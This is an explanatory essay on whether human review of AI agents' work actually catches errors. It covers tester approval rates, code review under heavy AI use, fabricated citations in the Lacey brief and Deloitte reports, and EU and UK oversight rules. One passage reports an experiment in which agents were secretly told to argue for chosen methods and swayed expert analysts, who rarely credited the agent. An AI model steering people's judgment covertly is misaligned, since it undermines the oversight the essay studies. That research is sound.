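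Plans also come less often, and at a natural pause before the work has started, when changing course takes little effort. Refusing a command in the middle of a job may mean stopping to work out what the agent was trying to do and how else it could do it.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often, because a short request leaves the agent to guess much of what the user wants. Suppose that 45% of plans and 3.5% of commands deserve to be rejected, and that users catch 87% of the bad ones in each group. They would then reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, as Anthropic reports, while checking both equally well. The tester study makes it hard to believe that users catch 87% of bad commands, but we can't tell from the rejection rates alone how much more carefully people read plans. Some users may also reject a plan they found no fault in because they changed their minds about what they wanted.

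People who do think about a plan may still end up agreeing with the agent. Anthropic tested this in an experiment described by Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told each agent to argue for one of them, picked at random, without distorting the data.

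The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Some had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. Those analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for either had not made a mistake. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured the option that pointed towards expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% otherwise. On a broader measure of the recommendation, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The experiment involved only one task, and its agents were instructed to persuade. It therefore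 shows that an agent can steer choices of method, but not that people would accept a bad plan as readily.

### Skilled staff with something at stake

Unlike a hired tester, the analyst who signs the medical briefing knows the subject and will suffer if the briefing is wrong, but that may not be enough to keep her reading the steps.

Knowledge helped the radiologists, but knowledgeable people can still be misled by AI advice. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the model's advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

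There is less evidence about the effect of stakes. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI system offered a deliberately wrong suggestion, they said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising them for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

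That is discouraging, but most of these people found the questions hard. A reward can make someone look more carefully, but it can't give her the knowledge to recognise a plausible bleeding rate. A specialist who has that knowledge might respond much more strongly to having something at stake. Small payments in an experiment are also a poor substitute for a professional reputation.

Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people an AI system can make mistakes reduces how much they adopt its biases. This finding doesn't show whether a warning would still work on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

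Anthropic still sees a role for human review. In March it said that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that the classifier was no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense if the reviewer sees a few important actions and has time to understand them, but much less if those actions arrive among dozens of routine ones. By the time the testers had seen that many, they had almost stopped refusing anything.

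Skilled people may not notice when they have become less careful in their checking. In the experiment with the 50 analysts, 77% later justified at least one choice with an argument the agent had made, sometimes in almost the same words, but only 15% said where it had come from. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire felt that the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Mediafax, those who had followed the agent most closely were about as confident in their conclusions as everyone else. So if a manager asks experienced staff whether they still think for themselves, some could sincerely say yes even though the agent had largely made their choices.

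## What happens to review when a whole organisation adopts AI?

Code review leaves records, so software companies don't have to rely on what their staff believe about their own checking. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a *pull request*, a page showing the lines the change adds and removes. Colleagues can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve the request, and then someone merges the change into the shared code. The site that hosts the code records who took each action and when.

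Code review is less detailed than step-by-step supervision because the reviewer usually sees the finished change without the searches and failed attempts behind it. But each pull request is a step in building a product, and later changes depend on it. Code review is the closest thing to step-checking that researchers can count across a whole organisation.

### A company that set out to double its output

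In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

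Conditions were unusually good for AI because the company did not limit how much its developers could use the tools. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the team compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has grown by 30% and the colleagues' by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). The team's main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The exact size of the effect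 is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The review figures are company-wide trends, not results of this comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

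The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People wrote a comment on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. If the starting shares held in early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time the company had 310 by April 2026, divided roughly like this:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
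|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But silent approvals almost tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

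A reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have just clicked quickly, and the records don't show which. Human checking therefore covered at most 68%, and possibly much less.

The company kept up mainly by having more work bypass its human reviewers. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests still fell, because a smaller share waited for a person to comment. Late in the period, the company began to allow some to merge with AI review and automatic approval.

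The shortage of attention affected everybody's code, not just code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that the AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. By the end, however, so few pull requests lacked the AI label that there was little to compare with.

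### What reviewers report at a larger company

Records show what reviewers did but not why. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of other developers there and received 2,590 usable responses. The survey asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted programming how review had changed since:

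| Compared with before AI-assisted programming | More, or harder | Less, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume of review | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
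| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Descriptions that lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows are a reason to trust the others a little more, because people who only wanted to complain about AI would probably have complained about tests and descriptions too. But only 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling with review may have been keener to answer. Respondents also relied on memory to compare the present with an earlier time. Each comparison except the one about volume rests on between 242 and 317 answers, because the survey showed each person only some of the questions.

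Using AI to review code did not seem to solve the problem of volume. Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much AI review people used or encountered, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because a heavy load leads people to try AI. This doesn't mean that the tools made matters worse, and the same people might have struggled even more without them.

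Of the users asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. This is compatible with the complaints about thoroughness, because a reviewer who finds more faults per hour with AI may still do a worse job on each pull request if she has half as long for it. Reviewers may also be wrong about the improvement, since the survey did not measure how many faults they caught.

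### Why nobody ends up doing the checking

The extra volume leaves reviewers less time. The interviews suggest that adopting AI also changes who checks the work and what they know when they check it.

An author who writes code by hand has to think about it at least once, but one who uses an agent can submit code she has never read. One interviewee said "people these days, they don't look at the code they're producing". When he asked why an author had made a particular choice, the answer was that the AI had made it and the author had left it like that. Another interviewee described trying to coach an agent through the author using it, and eventually finding that the reviewers carried more responsibility and the authors none.

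In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the burden on reviewers when a pull request arrives without a reason for the change, proper evidence that it works, or anyone prepared to maintain it. The reviewer then has to make up for what is missing. Their 239 respondents, from 31 countries, wanted a person to take responsibility for AI-authored work but did not reject it on principle.

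It is hard to say how widespread the problem is. The survey at the large company found no clear rise in faults that authors should have caught themselves, and fewer complaints that authors had ignored comments or wasted reviewers' time. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. Most also came from two repositories, one of which contains a lot of old code, which AI systems handle less well. Unread work may therefore fall mainly on a small group of senior people, whose judgement an organisation most needs to use well.

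Reviewers can also no longer save time by reading a careful colleague's code quickly and keeping their attention for newcomers and risky changes. The colleague may not have read the code she submits, so her record is weak evidence of its quality. One interviewee said he now had to examine every pull request "as if an intern has written the code".

When a reviewer can no longer tell which authors have read their code, review can take much longer even if the volume stays the same. Suppose she has ten pull requests, seven of them from people she trusts. If she spends five minutes on each of those and 30 minutes on each of the others, she needs 125 minutes. If she no longer knows whom to trust and spends 30 minutes on all ten, she needs 300. If she doesn't have the time, she has to read less without knowing where that is safe.

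*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners, possibly the same ones. Most said they started with less trust in AI-authored pull requests. They reported giving more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI than to the usual signs of authorship, but nobody observed them reviewing. Expertise is a sensible thing to look for, but it helps only if the expert applied it to the change under review.

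A well-written description used to be some evidence that the author understood the code, but now the agent can write the description too. This may be why respondents at the large company found that descriptions had improved while authors had become less able to explain their changes.

Organisations can make these problems worse by what they count. The company that doubled its output had a target for merged pull requests and apparently none for review. Reviewing a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's own total, and a serious objection lowers the colleague's total. At the large company, one interviewee mentioned a requirement to merge three pull requests a week. Another said that management assumes AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and that review time is "not factored into anything".

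Much of the additional output was probably real work. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, and found that pull requests had become larger. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the target did not show that the share of pull requests with a human comment had fallen by almost half, because the count would have been the same if every reviewer had read every line.

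Finally, several people and systems now share responsibility for each change, so each person can assume that it has been checked elsewhere. The author expects the reviewer to find any mistakes, while the reviewer sees that an AI checker has already commented. One interviewee avoided running AI review on other people's code because he would have to verify everything it reported. He thought that if a bot posted the same comments automatically, dealing with them was the reviewer's job.

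Adding a second checker can reduce the share of faults caught. Suppose one person who knows she is solely responsible catches 60% of faults. Two people working equally hard and missing faults independently would catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly less than the one person did alone. Nobody has measured whether reviewers at these companies relaxed to that extent. But a manager who saw two checks recorded instead of one would probably believe the process had become safer.

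The same could happen with the medical briefing. The analyst forwards what the agent wrote because her manager will read it. The manager approves it because the analyst is the specialist and an AI checker has raised no objection. All three appear in the record, but none of them has compared the bleeding rate with the trial's own table.

### Do open-source projects review AI-written code less?

Open-source review records are public, so researchers have studied far more of them than of company records. The open-source results look much more alarming at first. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had received no review or comment from any other person, compared with about 20% of those by people working without AI.

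The gap was widest for authors who had not contributed code to the project before. By the paper's counts, about 87% of their merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside human feedback, compared with 61% for the authors who had contributed the most code. On average, newcomers' AI-assisted changes took a little over four hours to merge, while those they made without AI took more than three and a half days.

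That is surprising, because projects normally review newcomers' code more closely. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy. They did not link usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may have been established members with a second account. They also did not examine whether the unreviewed code was worse.

The 79% seems to conflict with the finding from the company where AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review, but much of the difference may come from who was compared with whom. For example, two projects might each have 100 pull requests. One has a single developer, who uses AI for 80 of them and has nobody to review her work. The other has a team that uses AI for 20 and reviews everything. Across both projects, 80% of the AI-assisted pull requests have no review, compared with 20% of the others, even though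 neither project treats AI-assisted code differently.

The company study avoids most of this problem by comparing each author's AI-authored pull requests with the same author's other pull requests. *On Autopilot?* covers the same set of projects for both kinds of change, but it pools the projects, and the contributors differ greatly. Only 1,797 people made the AI-assisted changes, against about 24,000 for the rest. A company can also require its staff to review each other's work, whereas a volunteer who runs a project alone can merge changes without review.

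Another study supports this explanation. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of AI-generated pull requests had no review of any kind. When they looked only at projects for which they had both kinds of pull request, the figure was 29%, compared with 35% for human-written ones. Many of those reviews came from AI systems. Counting only reviews in which a person took part, their data show almost no difference:

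| Study | What counts as no review | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Merged without a review or comment from anyone except the author and bots | 79% | 20% |
| Duma and colleagues | No person took part in a review | 70% | 69% |

The two studies differ by nine percentage points on work with AI but by 49 on work without it, so the apparent gap between the two kinds of work depends heavily on which pull requests a study includes and what it counts as a review. Even when people took part, they may have been doing something other than reviewing. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on AI-generated pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests.

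Measured rates of independent review also depend on who counts as the author. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result could be classed as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones. It probably also explains an odd result in *On Autopilot?*, where under 2% of merged pull requests opened from an agent's own account lacked human feedback. The developer who requested the work would count as an outsider on those pull requests, whereas her reading isn't counted as review when she opens the pull request under her own name.

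Review of agents' work may also have improved. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Projects may have been careless with agents' work at first and later applied their normal rules to it.

More reviews don't necessarily mean more checking, though. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. They approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in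 general.

Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain the fall in comments better than justified trust does, because reviewers who had learned to trust an agent should still have inspected its code as closely as before. But the fall could also reflect better code, which gives a careful reader less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and the team did not measure code quality.

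*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in review in open-source projects for AI research and development, where human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

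The open-source evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that reviewers ignore code because an AI system wrote it. It fits better with what happened at the company, where people had more to review and wrote less about each piece.

### Did the missing review matter?

The best argument against worrying about this is that the company's code did not get noticeably worse. Programmers can *revert* a change that causes trouble, which means undoing it with another pull request. If less human review had let many more faults through, reverts should have made up a growing share of pull requests, but their share fell slightly.

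He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging one, these authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after their other changes. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, and the difference between the two figures was too small to distinguish from chance. The result was much the same after 14 days.

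Perhaps the lost review had added little. Even before the rise in volume, people wrote comments on only about 39% of pull requests, and some of those comments may have concerned style or naming. If reviewers stopped reviewing the safest changes first, the company could have saved many hours with little harm. In that case, an organisation that insisted on full human review would be wasting its best people's time.

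Automation may also have replaced work that human reviewers used to do. AI review grew more than fourfold, and the company's automated checks stay consistent and keep up with the work. If AI review and these checks caught most of the faults that human reviewers would have caught, we would expect flat revert rates. But the study recorded how often AI systems reviewed the code, not how many faults they found, so it can't separate this explanation from the previous one.

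The harm may exist but not have appeared in these figures. Developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault and decided that undoing it is the best response. The figures therefore do not include faults that nobody has found, and may not include smaller ones that developers fix without a revert. At the large company, one interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how almost everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after the code had gone in.

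Fast growth can also hide a rising fault rate. A 3.1-fold increase between early 2025 and April 2026 is roughly 10% a month. If 2% of pull requests eventually need a revert, and this takes three months to discover, then this month's reverts come from a month with about 25% fewer pull requests and equal only 1.5% of this month's total. The true rate could rise to almost 2.7% before the recorded share returned to 2%. For faults found within two weeks, the distortion is only about 5%, so the flat figures are good evidence about obvious faults but weaker evidence about slow ones. The steepest rise in AI-authored work came after November 2025, so slow faults in that work had at most five months to emerge.

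At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. This could be a sign of trouble if developers were repairing new bugs, but they may have been clearing a backlog of old ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They also identified fixes largely from pull request titles, which AI systems word more uniformly, and this may have inflated the count.

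If volume triples and the fault rate stays constant, the number of faults also triples. At a 2% fault rate, 100 pull requests contain two faulty ones and 310 contain about six. Customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the rate, though they also get more features and repairs.

Review has also been a way to mentor authors and keep up with the codebase, and a decline in either would not show up in reverts. In the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors had become less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. On whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed. If reviewers do understand less of the code, the problem may become apparent only when something breaks and nobody knows how the code works.

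A company could find out more by letting a random selection of low-risk changes skip human review, then comparing their faults over the following year with those of reviewed changes. None of these studies did that. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is all their evidence supports.

The flat revert rate is even less reassuring for other office work. People have several chances to notice a software fault, because programs crash, tests fail and customers complain. But the error in the briefing that reports 70% less bleeding would enter the organisation's records only if someone went back to the trial, so a manager who counted corrections might see none.

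## Do legal and professional duties to check AI work lead to real checking?

A software company can decide how much of its code people review. Lawyers, doctors and some public officials have less choice, because the law or their profession makes them responsible for what they sign. In the best-documented cases, that responsibility did not lead anyone to do the checking, though it did make it possible to find out afterwards who had looked at what.

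### A brief that each lawyer thought someone else had checked

In April 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, filed a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. The lawyers were from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. About nine of the citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The sanctions order from C.D. Cal. (2025), the federal district court for central California, comes with the lawyers' sworn statements, so we can trace how the false citations passed from one person to the next.

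The research step failed. A senior partner at Ellis George, busy preparing for a trial, used three AI tools to compile an outline with case citations. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools, so the lawyers there took it for an ordinary outline from a colleague they respected. An associate at K&L Gates then wrote the brief.

| Lawyer | What they checked | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
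| Senior partner, Ellis George | The drafts, but not the citations | Someone had completed a citation check |
| Associate, K&L Gates | The cases they had found themselves | The cases in the outline had already been checked |
| Partner, K&L Gates | The general argument of the draft | Finalising the brief would include a citation check |

This happened even though rules already required lawyers to check their work. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. The senior partner had read the state bar's guidance on AI and knew that he had to double-check sources. K&L Gates blocked its own lawyers from using specialist legal AI tools until they had been trained, but that policy did not cover AI work that arrived by email.

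Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute over documents, found the brief interesting and looked up the decisions it cited to learn more. He couldn't find two of them. He told the lawyers, who corrected those two the same day and sent the brief back with about six other errors still in it. They checked every citation only after he demanded a full explanation, and they had a list of the errors within three days.

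So the lawyers were able to do the check. At five minutes per citation, it would have taken a little over two hours.

Wilner threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue, denied her request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called it "a collective debacle" and punished no lawyer individually. If a lawyer's time costs $500 an hour, the check would have cost about $1,100, so the payment alone would justify checking if the chance of having to pay it were above 4%. But that incentive can't work on people who believe the work has already been checked.

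Some judges now ask for a more specific promise. Law360's *Judges AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist* reports that José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires lawyers to identify any AI-generated passages, name the tools and certify that all citations have been checked. In *Lacey*, K&L Gates could have left out the passages and tools in good faith, because its lawyers didn't know about the tools. The certification might have helped more, because whoever signed it would have had a reason to ask who had checked the citations, but lawyers could also come to sign it as a formality.

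### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

The fault came from a clerical step. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. According to a letter from Deloitte that the Department of Finance released, the team also used AI just before it delivered the report, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations using a source list, draft citations and a style guide that the team supplied. Hardly anyone would think to question a step like formatting footnotes or, in the medical briefing, converting units.

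The next reader did not notice that a footnote cited a book its named author never wrote. The footnote gave a real law professor as the author, a real publisher, a year and page numbers (47–9). The first part of DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* cites the book as an example of the academic literature Deloitte had consulted.

Deloitte's staff were supposed to catch these errors. In its letter of 2 September, the firm said that the team had been trained to review AI output against source materials, and that the review had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if someone reviewed the citations, but less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. It is unclear from either statement how many sources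 anyone opened.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors. He told the Associated Press, in Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, that he knew at once a book cited in the report was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". Its supposed author was a colleague, and the title was outside her field. DEWR heard about the errors from a journalist on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The Finance Department also learned of them from the media, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (The Greens, 2025), an opposition party's account of a Senate hearing.

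DEWR then complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, and demanded the final payment of A$97,587 back. Deloitte repaid it and reissued the report after a review under its chief risk officer. The covering letter mentions a new disclosure about the use of AI on the code, which DEWR had approved, but doesn't mention AI in connection with the citations. DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026, and its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) gives the reason only as "identified corrections".

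The review itself had found a similar failure in the welfare system. The law required a senior official or a delegate to make certain discretionary decisions about penalties, but Deloitte's corrected report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found no record of any human making them. Two faults in how the system applied the rules had gone unnoticed for over five years. Together with a third fault, they had harmed at least 1,326 people. The invented books don't undermine these findings, which rest on the department's own documents and on interviews. Officials may have decided some cases without leaving a record, but the department couldn't show that they had.

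### How often does this happen?

In both cases an outsider noticed the fault, so there are probably others that nobody has noticed. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) describes similar problems at the other three Big Four firms, EY, KPMG and PwC. In one KPMG report, only five of 45 citations led to real sources. The findings come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and benefits from such stories.

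In the EY case, a finance blog had invented a report by the consultancy McKinsey, and EY's research tool appears to have picked it up from there. A checker who searched for the title might have found the blog and taken it as evidence that the report existed.

In medical research, where authors take formal responsibility for their papers, fabricated references give a rough rate of missed checks. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports a study in *The Lancet* that found them in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023. That is still only about one paper in 175. Researchers also use AI far more than in 2023, so the rise doesn't mean that those who use it check less.

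Penalties may not change much at a large firm either. In 2026 Western Australia demanded an A$166,000 refund from Deloitte for a report on merging universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, which relays *The Guardian*, describes invented references and a table that added $514 million and $145 million to get $399 million, an error a spreadsheet formula would have caught. Deloitte had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, though it isn't clear that AI produced the wrong totals. The state later suspended the firm from most government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

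### When checking takes more than looking something up

These cases may make checking look easier than it is, because anyone can find out whether a book exists. In medicine, a checker often needs expertise to recognise a fault. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors simulated patient messages with AI-written draft replies, a few of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and they sent more than a third of them unedited.

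The participants were qualified and were doing a task they are responsible for in ordinary practice. But no patient was at risk, which may have made them less careful. They might also do better at checking AI-written notes of consultations they had held themselves, because they would remember what the patient said.

Insurers have faced the same question about whether a doctor's signature reflects real checking. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. ProPublica said the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a simple way to sort claims for low-cost tests.

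Patients sued Cigna, partly because their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. The judge ruled on whether the patients had a valid legal claim, not on how Cigna's doctors had worked. Still, the ruling suggests that a signature may not satisfy a promise of human judgement if the person signing had no time to exercise it.

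### What the EU AI Act and other rules require

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and decisions about public benefits. Three articles matter most for checking:

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider that develops the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
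| 14 | Mainly the provider | People can oversee the system effectively: understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

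These duties would probably not have covered the *Lacey* brief or Deloitte's footnotes, because drafting help of this kind isn't on the high-risk list. They probably wouldn't cover the medical briefing either. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Providers must state how accurate their systems are, but no article sets the share of errors that the person overseeing a system must catch. A hospital could therefore train its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and keep every log, and its doctors could still miss two-thirds of the errors.

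Data protection regulators have tried to define real review more closely. Under UK and EU law, people have extra protection when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them, so an organisation might add a token human reviewer to avoid these protections. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says human involvement counts as meaningful only if reviewers actively check the recommendation, weigh it against all the available data, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decision as fully automated.

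This is a better test than a signature because the organisation has to produce evidence. But frequent agreement is as hard to interpret as silent approval in code review.

Governments have begun to write separate guidance for agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and recommends that organisations define the points at which a person must approve an agent's actions. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm writes that the framework treats monitoring by other AI systems as a basic expectation for agents with real autonomy, because such agents can produce logs faster than any team could read them. The firm dismisses memos that tell staff to review carefully as "theater". It recommends random checks that staff can't anticipate, and a clear right for staff to stop the agent without being blamed for the delay.

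### Could a duty to oversee make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many of these rules do harm. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to the algorithm too often or override it in the wrong cases, yet the policies still make the algorithm look safe. An agency can then justify adopting a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and when something goes wrong, people blame that person instead of those who chose or built the system.

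Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it.

In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that marked student tests, and told them that university regulations required a human check. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the participants' main requests was for a clear idea of what their job was.

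Green's argument applies well to the doctors who missed planted errors, and to Cigna's doctors if ProPublica's figures are right, since nobody can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. It applies less well to *Lacey*, where the lawyers found every problem once they looked, but nobody had the job of looking. The blame also fell on organisations rather than on the most junior person. Wilner made the two firms pay, and in Australia the money came from Deloitte.

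Green would still allow governments to use oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the agency's proposed form of oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan. This answers much of his own criticism, because a promise of human review would no longer be enough to win approval.

A rule of this kind would have to require results. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which an organisation can't demonstrate with a training certificate. It could instead report its reviewers' detection rate and false alarms in a test with seeded errors, and how long they had for each case. Anthropic's hired testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Under such a rule, an organisation whose staff had the same result could no longer present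 human approval as its main safeguard, and would have to redesign the task, automate the check or stop using the system for that purpose.

Such a rule also has problems. An organisation that sets its own test can plant errors that are easy to find, and reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual. A regulator could supply the test cases, but it would need expertise in every field from radiology to insurance. Small organisations might find the testing too expensive. No government has shown that it can enforce such a rule, so the main argument for it is that weaker rules have worked poorly.

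Even weak rules have some value because they let someone investigate. Wilner could demand sworn explanations because the lawyers answered to the court, and the public can read Deloitte's letters because Australian law lets people request government documents. If a private company's staff had sent the same false citations to their own managers, there might have been no record of who had checked them.

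The chance that someone will discover an error also varies. A judge or an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up a citation, which is why the errors in the *Lacey* brief were found in less than a day. Few people have a similar reason to check the footnotes of a consultant's report. A duty to check is therefore likely to work better where someone else will later test the work, and the medical briefing has no opposing side to test it.

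A law could require the organisation behind that briefing to name the analyst responsible, keep the log and pay compensation if a patient is harmed. Investigators could then find out that nobody had compared the 2.4 with the trial's table. The analyst would still need enough time to check, and a screen that shows both numbers with their units, to catch the error before the briefing goes out.

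## What do seamless interfaces hide, and which displays help people find errors?

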